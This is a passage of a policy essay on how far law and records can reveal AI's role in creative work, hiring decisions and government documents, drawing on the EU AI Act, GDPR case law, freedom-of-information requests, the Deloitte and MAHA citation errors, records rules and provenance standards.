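The WGA has the best documentation rules. When writers dispute who deserves credit on a film, the company must give the guild the script, everything the participating writers wrote and all available source material. Companies must also notify every participating writer of the proposed credits. If a studio had presented an AI draft as a human's work, someone would eventually have to name a nonexistent writer.

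But the contract also provides that an AI draft is not source material, so a studio could argue that it doesn't have to include the draft in the package. A separate duty to furnish "all available information relative to the arbitration" probably covers the draft, but it would help if the guild asked explicitly for AI drafts. The guild also asks members to report any AI they come across at work, and it can raise those reports at the meetings about each company's AI use. None of these measures would reveal that notes an executive gave aloud came from a model.

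A director sees each day's footage and helps make decisions about sets and casting, so she can compare what happens on her production with what the studio told her when it hired her. She is much less likely to notice an AI tool that an outside effects company uses, or one that the studio used before she arrived.

SAG-AFTRA can spot a synthetic performer fairly easily if the film has a speaking part but no actor on the payroll for it. A replica is harder to spot because the actor it imitates did work on the film. She may recognise a line she never spoke, but she would have nothing to recognise if the studio used the replica only for an internal test and then deleted it.

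Netflix can question contractors about their AI use and refuse to work with those who mislead it. Its preference for secure business tools, meant to keep scripts and images from leaking, may also help it detect undisclosed use, because business accounts often keep a history of prompts that the employer can see. But a designer who wanted to hide her AI use would use an ordinary chatbot account on her phone, which would not share its history with her employer.

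The Copyright Office mostly relies on what applicants write. In one early case, it registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2022, then found social media posts explaining that the pictures came from the image generator Midjourney. It replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the pictures themselves.

Lawsuits also help enforce the office's rule, but not the awards' rules. If a studio sues someone for copying, the defendant gains by showing that a model made the disputed part, and can demand the production's files and question its staff under oath. This works best for valuable films, because few people copy or sue over the others. The defendant can also get only material that matters to the copyright claim, so the prompts behind a fishing village that humans drew and built would come up only if the defendant argued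 that those humans had copied the model's design.

Awards bodies have nothing comparable. Rival entrants have a motive to expose hidden AI use but no right to see anyone's files, and a jury watches only the finished film. When an awards body does learn of hidden AI use, it will usually be because a crew member mentioned it in an interview or somebody forgot to replace a file. A body that wanted more evidence could require finalists to keep their concept art and drafts and show a sample on request. Ten finalists could probably manage that, and a studio that had already collected its contractors' reports would have done most of the work.

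## When does the law treat AI's preparatory work as part of a decision about a person?

Screenwriters and actors have unions that bargain over who must be told about AI use, but a job applicant has to rely on the general law. Suppose a hospital in the EU receives 300 applications for one pharmacist's post. Software ranks them, and a personnel officer reads the top 30, interviews five and writes the rejection letters herself. The applicant ranked 212th receives a letter that contains no AI text, although no person has read his application.

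Two EU laws can treat the ranking as part of the decision to reject him. Under the AI Act, this depends on what the maker intends the software to do. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, it depends on how heavily the hospital relies on the ranking.

### The high-risk list

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An AI system is normally "high-risk" if its provider, the organisation that develops it, intends it for a listed use. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

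Article 26(11) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The hospital would have to tell all 300 applicants about the software, whoever wrote the letters. This process-based rule will be one of the broadest in force anywhere when it starts to apply in December 2027.

The list is exhaustive and does not include summarising a public consultation, so it does not cover the ministry analyst. It does include AI that helps a judge research the facts and the law, so some of the research that American federal judges reported doing with AI in the survey described earlier could be high-risk in Europe.

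### Four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk class if it is intended for one of these tasks:

- A narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data or detecting duplicates.
- Improving the result of a completed human activity, such as polishing a text that somebody has already drafted.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
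- A preparatory task, which comes before the assessment itself. Indexing, searching and linking files are the Act's examples.

The reason for all four is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome. The Act's preamble defines this as having no impact "on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making".

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their work performance, health or reliability. Software that ranks pharmacists by suitability does this, so the hospital's supplier could not claim an exemption by calling the ranking preparatory, even if an officer read every application afterwards.

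### How the Commission reads "preparatory"

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed interpretation of these exemptions. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from it.

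The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider can't avoid high-risk classification by requiring a human to review the output. Human oversight is already a duty for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if it also exempted them. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory.

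A system that informs an official's assessment counts as preparatory only if it supplies general information. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that points a benefits officer to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the claimant's case. A tool that evaluates the case or recommends an outcome is not preparatory. In a visa office, software may scan files, sort documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, as long as it doesn't rank or hide documents or label any "less useful".

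Recruitment gets the fullest treatment, and the draft separates tools that sort applications from tools that score them:

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Converts file formats or puts degrees into standard categories | Exempt |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters search | Exempt |
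| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk |
| Searches job boards and CV databases and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Gives applicants a "low", "medium" or "high" risk rating after background checks | High-risk; profiling rules out any exemption |

The shortlisting tool is high-risk even though recruiters choose the search criteria, because it determines whom they see. The European Commission treats analysis that affects who reaches the next stage as filtering, whatever the provider calls it. A tool is high-risk if it "appreciably influences" the process, even if it doesn't settle the hiring decision.

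The exempt database is harder to reconcile with this. If the software misreads a CV and records six years of experience as six months, a recruiter who searches for five years will never see that candidate, which has the same effect as a low rank. The database makes no judgement about merit, so it is less likely to discriminate systematically, but an omission can still end an application. The Commission could reasonably make the exemption depend on whether recruiters can still see every application, as it does with the visa files.

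AI summaries raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model condenses a benefit claimant's 60-page file to one page and recommends nothing. Unlike the tool in the Commission's benefits example, it analyses the claimant's own case. If the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the officer may refuse the claim for lack of evidence. On a narrow reading of "preparatory", the summariser should be high-risk, though a provider could argue that summarising is "processing", which the Act's preamble also lists as preparatory.

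Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. If a CV reader passes its results to a ranking program, the European Commission assesses the two together. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another.

These classifications do not depend on a tool's measured effect on decisions. The university admissions officers in the experiment described earlier barely responded to a predictive score, yet a tool that scored applicants that way would be high-risk in the EU. This makes sense for a rule that applies before a product is sold, when nobody can yet measure how users will respond. But a provider could also lawfully exempt a search tool that turns out to change many decisions.

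### When the officer uses a chatbot

If the personnel officer has no recruitment software, they might paste the 300 CVs into a general chatbot. According to the European Commission, a general system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them.

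If the provider clearly excludes recruitment, an organisation that uses a general system for it may take on the provider's duties under Article 25, because it has changed the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The hospital could then have to provide the documentation and do the testing normally required of a software company. The hospital might not realise this, since an officer who uses a chatbot to save time is unlikely to report that she has changed its intended purpose.

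### Who checks an exemption?

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies and must write down its assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. The European Commission expects the document to cover the system's purpose, why it falls on the list, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. Regulators can ask for the document at any time and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

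The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty as part of its plan to simplify the Act, but the Council and the Parliament put it back, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported during the negotiations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps registration because it is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

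However, the amendment removed two items from the entry, including the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk. The public will be able to see that a company claims its CV tool does only preparatory work, but not the company's reasons. Entries for law enforcement and migration systems are not public at all. The change must save companies little, because they still have to write the full assessment for regulators. The summary would have let applicants' groups and competitors spot weak claims.

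The same amendment postponed the rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that providers need were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers high-risk systems already on the market or in use by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital that buys ranking software in 2027 and never significantly upgrades it might therefore never have to tell applicants about it under the Act. Suppliers update such software often, though, and regulators will have to decide which updates are significant.

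### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The 270 applicants whose files nobody opened have a good argument that the software alone rejected them. The case is harder when a person formally decides.

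The EU Court of Justice addressed this question on 7 December 2023, in a judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

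The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA did know, but it would not have had to tell her. Counting the score as the decision makes SCHUFA responsible for explaining it.

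The test's weak point is that the Court did not define "strongly". Evidence that lenders nearly always follow the score does not prove that the score causes the refusals, because some applicants had low incomes and would have been turned down anyway. Similarly, the Dane County judges usually agreed with their risk score but decided much the same without it. But lenders often have a written minimum score, which is direct evidence of influence. An employer who glances at a ranking before reading the applications leaves no such evidence.

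A second ruling, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025, settled what the explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to understand which of her data the check used and how, and that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

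The judgments concerned scores, but their reasoning probably also applies to generative AI. If a chatbot writes "do not interview" on an application and the officer almost always follows such recommendations, the recommendation has the same effect as a score. A summary with no recommendation is unlikely to count as a decision, however much it leaves out.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because the automated part need not be decisive. It covers decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

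A good answer to the pharmacist in 212th place would be that software ranked the applications and the officer read only the top 30, which did not include his. He would learn much more from that than from the rejection letter. He would not learn why he ranked 212th, although the GDPR might entitle him to an explanation.

The right under Article 86 does not apply if the provider has validly exempted the system, so a candidate whose CV a database misread could not use it to find out. The candidate has no say in the provider's assessment and may not know that the system exists. People also probably can't rely on the right before December 2027, because the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until then. Article 86 itself formally took effect on 2 August 2026 with most of the Act, since the 2026 amendment did not change it.

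### Why human review ends one duty and not the other

Under Article 50 of the same Act, by contrast, the labelling duty ends once a human has substantively reviewed the work under editorial responsibility, though material changes by AI after the sign-off bring it back, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are further along than its draft on high-risk systems. It approved their content on 20 July 2026, but they will apply only after translation and formal adoption (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

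The hospital doesn't have to label an AI-written page about a measles outbreak if a doctor has reviewed it. But AI software that the hospital uses to rank applicants stays in the high-risk class however much people review its rankings.

The difference is partly justified. Anyone can read the measles page, compare it with other sources and complain to the hospital, which is responsible for it. The rejected applicant can't see the ranking, so he depends on the hospital to tell him it exists.

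The editorial exception is harder to justify when the harm comes from an omission, like the missing objection in the ministry analyst's case, because the exception doesn't require the reviewer to go back to the sources.

### Canada and New York City

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has covered preparatory work since its adoption in 2019. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. It covers assessments related to an administrative decision as well as the decision itself. The government's guide to its scope includes systems that only present relevant information to an official. The benefit summary, which is hard to classify under EU law, would therefore fall under the directive.

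Under Canada's directive, a department must assess a system's impact before using it, publish the result and assign the system one of four levels. The duties to give notice, explain decisions and involve people grow with the level, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity. The software can find routine applicants eligible, while officers handle the rest, but sorting alone is enough to bring the system under the directive.

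The directive can be this broad partly because it binds only federal institutions. A Canadian bank or private hospital can rank people without following it.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to private employers but has a much higher threshold. It covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. Employers must then commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

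The hospital's ranking would meet this test, because the officer used only the ranking to choose which applications to read. If she read them all and gave the ranking the same weight as experience, the law would not apply, and candidates would not be told about the ranking. The rule is more precise than "draws strongly", but only the employer knows how much weight it gave the ranking, and it has reason to understate it.

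For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers in the city for the required disclosures and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that posts nothing may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool plays too small a part in its decisions for the law to apply.

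## Can the public find out that AI helped to write a government document?

A rejected job applicant may one day have a right to ask about the software that ranked him, but readers of a policy paper or regulation have no such right, because the document doesn't decide any one person's case. They can check a public register or request the agency's prompts, if it kept them. In the best-known recent cases, the public first learned of the AI use from a minister's remark, false citations or staff who talked to reporters.

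### Peter Kyle's questions to ChatGPT

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. The New European credits Chris Stokel-Walker, who writes for New Scientist, with the idea of requesting Kyle's chats under freedom-of-information law.

Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused the first request, which sought his full history. *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explained that the account mixed personal and official chats, that only the official ones fell under the law, and that separating them would take more than the legal limit of 24 hours' work. But DSIT also suggested wording for a request that would succeed, asking for a plain text copy of the prompts Kyle had entered as secretary of state and the responses he received. It received that request the same day and answered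 it four weeks later.

The release, DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), is fairly harmless. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion means, and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics. His one policy question was why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons and suggested grants, training and cheaper tools. Kyle's department made policy on this subject, but the release has no dates and doesn't link the answer to any government document, so nobody can tell whether it influenced one.

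Later requests were less successful. DSIT (2025) refused one about four other ministers as "vexatious" because reviewing the material would be too burdensome. It refused another on cost grounds and advised the requester to name the chatbot, the minister and a range of dates. A requester therefore has to know a lot about the AI use before asking about it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

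In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. The review included checking the system's computer code against the law. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a welfare academic raised concerns that the report cited works that did not exist, and a journalist at the Australian Financial Review took these concerns to the department and the firm. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

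Deloitte then described two uses of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to the more important one, in which a tool based on ChatGPT, in the department's own cloud account, helped to analyse the code. Just before delivery, Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and an in-house system to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. This second use produced the errors, and the firm's reviewers caught only some of them.

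According to letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released, Deloitte had not told the department that AI caused the errors, and had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of the contract, A$97,587.11 of about A$440,000. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte repaid it.

The corrected report has a new passage in its methodology that discloses the agreed use of AI on the code. Readers had not known about this use, though the department had all along, and it bore directly on the review's main question of whether the system worked as intended. If Deloitte's staff had formatted the footnotes by hand, the public would probably never have learned that a model helped to assess the code.

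According to the Oberon Review, the Australian government has since planned standard contract clauses that would make consultants responsible for AI-assisted work and require transparency about it. The clauses should help the agency that pays for a report, but the report's readers will benefit only if the agency passes the information on.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children that cited more than 500 sources. NOTUS looked up the citations, wrote to the listed authors and reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. PolitiFact counted four invented titles and three papers whose findings the report had misdescribed. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told NOTUS that she had not written the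 paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name.

According to *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025), The Washington Post then found the string "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have noticed in their own output, in some of the report's links. This is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT at least for the references, though officials did not confirm it. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and referred the question about AI to the health department, which did not answer PolitiFact.

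Some of the report's substance changed, although the health department insisted that it had not. The original put overprescription at 25 to 40 percent of mild asthma cases and cited a paper that does not exist. The corrected version gives no figure and refers only to "evidence of overprescription". A model may have invented the number along with the paper, or an official may have written the number and asked a model for a source. Only the prompts would show which happened, and nothing in the White House's answer suggested that anyone had kept them.

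### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation writes the safety rules for aircraft, pipelines and trains. In December 2025 a presenter showed more than 100 of its staff how the department's version of Gemini, Google's AI model, could produce a proposed rule within minutes, and said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. ProPublica reported this from internal records and interviews with six employees. At a later meeting the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

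One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published. The department did not comment. A well-proofread draft would contain no false citations for a reporter to find, so the evidence came entirely from insiders. Their account does not name the rule, so airlines and passengers may since have commented on it without knowing that AI had helped to write it.

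### Registers of AI systems

US federal agencies publish inventories of the AI systems they use. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* lists an ongoing project to add Gemini to the agency's email, documents and spreadsheets to help staff summarise and draft. Readers can learn from this that AI might have contributed to almost any document the agency writes, but not which ones it helped to write. Australian agencies also have to publish how they use AI, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*.

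Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments must give more detail, using a template that covers a tool's purpose, its data, how it works and how people oversee it. The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Consult, the tool for sorting consultation responses, is easy to describe in the template because it does one job. A general chatbot is harder to describe because its influence depends on what each official asks it. An official who opens a free chatbot in her browser may also be using a system that her department has never listed.

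### Records laws

Records law determines whether a prompt is kept long enough for anyone to request it, and US authorities disagree about what to keep. In August 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sent federal agencies a memo on how the Federal Records Act applies to AI. The Act requires agencies to document their policies and decisions adequately. Under the memo, using AI does not by itself create a record, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Prompts and outputs may count as records if they influence the agency's wider operations. Staff need not keep material from AI used for "personal convenience", FedScoop reported.

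An official may use a chatbot privately for convenience, but its output can still influence a decision. US federal regulations have long treated rough notes and preliminary drafts as records if their author circulated them and they contain unique information that helps to explain a decision. If the ministry analyst's American counterpart had a model summarise the public's comments and showed the summary to nobody, the summary would not meet the circulation requirement, even though it determined which objections she knew about.

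Ramzanali and Mullins argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their AI interactions. NARA's approach has a practical defence, because agencies don't keep every web search or telephone call either, and somebody would have to sort through all the chats. But it lets the person whose work a record might call into question decide whether to keep one.

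Some authorities have broader rules. U.S. Army (2025) guidance makes the owners of AI systems responsible for managing all user interactions, including prompts, as records. In Washington State, any exchange with generative AI that relates to public business is a public record, under Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024). King County adds that how long staff must keep an exchange depends on its content and function, so they can presumably delete trivial chats early. The Army's approach works well for systems that the Army runs, because software can save the prompts automatically, but it can't capture conversations on a soldier's own phone.

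### Access laws and internal deliberation

Access laws let anyone request what an authority has kept. In the UK, prompts and outputs from work use fall under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the Act, says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that if a tool stores past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. It adds that an output isn't exempt merely because it is inaccurate. According to The New European, earlier requests for ministers' web searches failed on the ground that a search creates no new information. A minister who types the same question into a search engine and a chatbot may therefore have to disclose only the chatbot conversation.

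Requests also fail when the authority holds no relevant information or won't confirm whether it does. In December 2025 the ICO accepted, on the balance of probabilities, that the Home Office held no information on the ChatGPT use that one person had asked about (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2025). The UK tax authority, HMRC, at first admitted holding information about language models in its team that checks research tax claims, then refused to confirm or deny it. In 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held any (SCL, *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, 2025; Pinsent Masons, *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC*). That ruling matters for secrecy about AI in general, but it did not concern drafts or policy advice.

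Both countries protect internal deliberation. British authorities can withhold information about policy in development, or information whose release would inhibit frank advice, unless the public interest favours disclosure. In the US, the deliberative-process privilege lets agencies withhold drafts and advice that precede a decision. The Department of Housing and Urban Development relied on it when the legal group Democracy Forward asked for the prompts and answers behind official policies. The city of Colorado Springs used a state version of the privilege to protect its mayor's chatbot conversations.

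Reporters used Washington State's records law to obtain ChatGPT logs from two cities. They found that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham, seeking state money for a Native American tribe, was copied word for word from the chatbot. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), by the lawyer Steve Zansberg, describes these examples and says that, as of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether access laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots.

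Even a successful records request may be answered too late for the requester to comment on a proposed rule. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that Americans filed a record 1.7 million federal requests in the last fiscal year and that the backlog was the largest ever. A simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, while agencies usually take comments on a proposed rule for 30 to 60 days. At that speed, someone who asked for the prompts behind a proposed transport rule on the day it appeared would receive them months after comments closed.

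### Oregon's external-facing rule

Oregon's policy, described earlier, avoids this delay by requiring a disclosure on external-facing content, so readers don't have to ask. It is more lenient with internal documents, which makes sense because colleagues, unlike members of the public, can ask the author in person.

Oregon wants the notice in plain words where people will read it, such as "AI-assisted draft. Reviewed by staff." If the health report had carried that line, doctors might have checked its references on the first day. But the line doesn't show whether a model formatted the footnotes or analysed the evidence, which was the distinction that mattered in Deloitte's case. Oregon also forbids agencies to name the model. This keeps the notice short, but a reader filing a records request would not know which chatbot to name, and DSIT rejected requests for being too vague.

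The audience test also misses earlier influence. An agency head might choose a policy after reading an internal memo whose options came from brainstorming with a chatbot. The memo needs no notice because Oregon exempts brainstorming before drafting. If staff then write the public announcement themselves, it may not carry a notice either.

### Frank thinking and the public's interest

American courts protect deliberation because officials give blunter advice when they don't expect it to be published. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in 2021, when it let wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions about a planned rule on power-plant cooling. The same reasoning applies to some extent to officials' prompts, as it does to judges'. An official might not ask a chatbot for the best arguments against her minister's plan if a journalist could read the question. Kyle's request for a simple explanation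 of antimatter was sensible preparation, yet newspapers around the world covered his chats. Officials who fear such coverage could stop asking, or switch to private accounts that aren't archived. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

The argument for withholding is weaker for the chatbot's answers. The prospect of publication won't make a model soften its advice, though an answer can reveal the question. In *Montrose Chemical v. Train* (1974), a federal appeals court held that an agency could withhold its staff's summaries of public evidence, because the choice of facts would reveal how the staff had weighed the evidence. If a model chose the facts, releasing its summary would reveal much less about anyone's judgement. The agency could reply that the official adopted the model's selection by relying on it. No court has yet chosen between these views.

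Zansberg argues that the public is entitled to the prompts, the training data and the programming, just as it may know who helped to shape a policy. But people can often find out who advised a minister without being able to read the advice, so the comparison supports disclosing only that AI was involved and which system it was. Disclosing the prompts needs a separate justification, and agencies do not hold commercial chatbots' training data.

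The conflict is harder to resolve because prompts would be most useful to the public while a rule is still open for comment, which is when the claim to secrecy is strongest. British tribunals tend to give less weight to officials' need to deliberate in private once the government has announced the policy, while the American privilege can last for 25 years.

Since the 1970s, US courts have generally required agencies to publish the technical studies behind a proposed regulation in time for people to criticise them. Under this principle, if the Department of Transportation used an AI model to analyse accident reports and relied on the result to set a braking standard, it would arguably have to publish that analysis, with enough detail about the method for engineers to test it. The department could still withhold a prompt asking Gemini to tidy the preamble.

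## What records would make AI influence traceable, and can they be checked?

Access laws and court orders can only produce records that somebody kept. AI use can leave traces in the system's logs, saved prompts, a document's version history, a stored first draft, and signed data attached to the finished file. Most of these would not show that the ministry analyst used AI, because she read an AI summary of 200 consultation responses and then typed her advice herself.

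### Where the trail ends

The company that provides her chatbot probably has a log of the prompt and the summary. The ministry may have one too if it runs the system or pays for a business account. Such a log proves what the model showed her, but not that it influenced her.

A writer decides how long to keep the prompts she saves, unless a records law covers them. She also chooses what to save, so she might keep the summary she used and discard four others she tried.

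Version history records how a document grew. According to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Humanly* presents a rival writing platform, most tools that track it depend on a host such as Google Docs. These tools often show typed and pasted text but little about AI help. Going by public documentation, they found that only two of seven other products logged AI assistance. Their own platform does, but only for its built-in assistant. The analyst's version history would accurately show a person typing for an afternoon, but not what she had read beforehand.

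A stored first draft can last longer. California's law on police reports requires departments to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. Under a similar rule, the ministry would have the analyst's three draft options, but perhaps not the summary that misled her, because it wasn't a draft of her paper.

Signed provenance data travels with the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a technical standard for it, and its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how the standard works for AI. The software that creates or edits a file writes statements about it, such as the time, the tool and whether a model generated the content. It adds a fingerprint computed from the file's contents and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check whether the file or the record has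 changed since signing. The record can, for example, mark paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF as AI-written and include the prompt.

Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, validation establishes only that the statements in a record belong to the file, are correctly formed and haven't been tampered with. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection, points out that a valid signature doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. The standard has a place for material that somebody fed into a model, but this doesn't cover a person reading an AI summary, because reading is not a computational process. If an analyst read such a summary and then wrote a paper herself, her word processor could sign the paper as human work without recording anything false.

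| Trace | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| System log | AI provider, employer or both | Set by contract or policy; at least six months for high-risk systems under the AI Act | It shows the output but not what the user did with it |
| Saved prompts | The user | Until she deletes them, unless a records law applies | She decides what to save |
| Version history | The document's host | As long as the host keeps it | A person who reads a summary and types afresh looks like any other writer |
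| First draft | The organisation that used the AI | In California, as long as the police report | It can't show facts that the draft left out |
| Signed provenance data | Anyone who has the file | As long as the record stays available with the file | A new document starts a new record |

Signed or marked files should become more common. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, providers of generative systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-made in a machine-readable way. These marks will help identify AI text that survives in a document.

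### Six months of logs

The AI Act also requires logs, but only for high-risk systems, which include the hospital's ranking software but not the analyst's summariser. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

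The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the match. Providers of recruitment software must work out which events are relevant. The one technical standard available so far won't answer that question because it covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

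Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, such as a hospital. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a hospital that rents software running on the supplier's computers may have no logs to keep. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

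Like the other high-risk rules, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Six months is short for the person affected. An applicant whom the hospital rejects in January might not hear about the ranking until September, and by then the hospital may no longer have a record of it to explain.

A log of the ranking also doesn't show what the personnel officer did with it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisation also needs evidence of human oversight, including a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For the hospital, a list of the applications the officer opened would be more useful than either, because it would show that she read 30 of the 300.

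### Comparing the draft with the signed version

Suppose a model drafts a 500-word assessment of a benefit claim, and the official who signs it replaces 40 words with 40 of her own. She has kept 460 of the 500 words, or 92 percent of the draft. If she then adds another 60 words, that figure stays the same, but the model's words make up only 460 of 560, or 82 percent, of the final text. An auditor who reports a percentage therefore has to say whether it is a share of the draft or of the final text.

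Either figure measures text and may not reflect how much judgement she exercised. She may have spent an hour checking every fact and found the draft right, or spent two minutes improving its style. Changing "can" to "cannot" may reverse the decision while keeping 99.8 percent of the draft, and rewriting every sentence can keep all of the claims but almost none of the words.

Suppose the claimant's file includes a doctor's letter that the model left out of its draft. The letter is also missing from the signed version, so comparing the two does not reveal the omission, and the retained share is 92 percent whether or not the letter exists. Finding the omission requires comparing the draft with the file. An organisation that stores AI drafts should therefore also be able to identify exactly which documents the model received.

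### What a detector's flag is worth

Where nobody kept records, some editors rely on AI detectors. A hypothetical detector might flag 80 percent of papers containing AI-written text and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. If 2,000 of 10,000 papers contained AI text, it would correctly flag 1,600, miss 400, and wrongly flag 400 others, so one flag in five would be wrong. If only 500 of the 10,000 contained AI text, it would make 400 correct flags and 475 wrong ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

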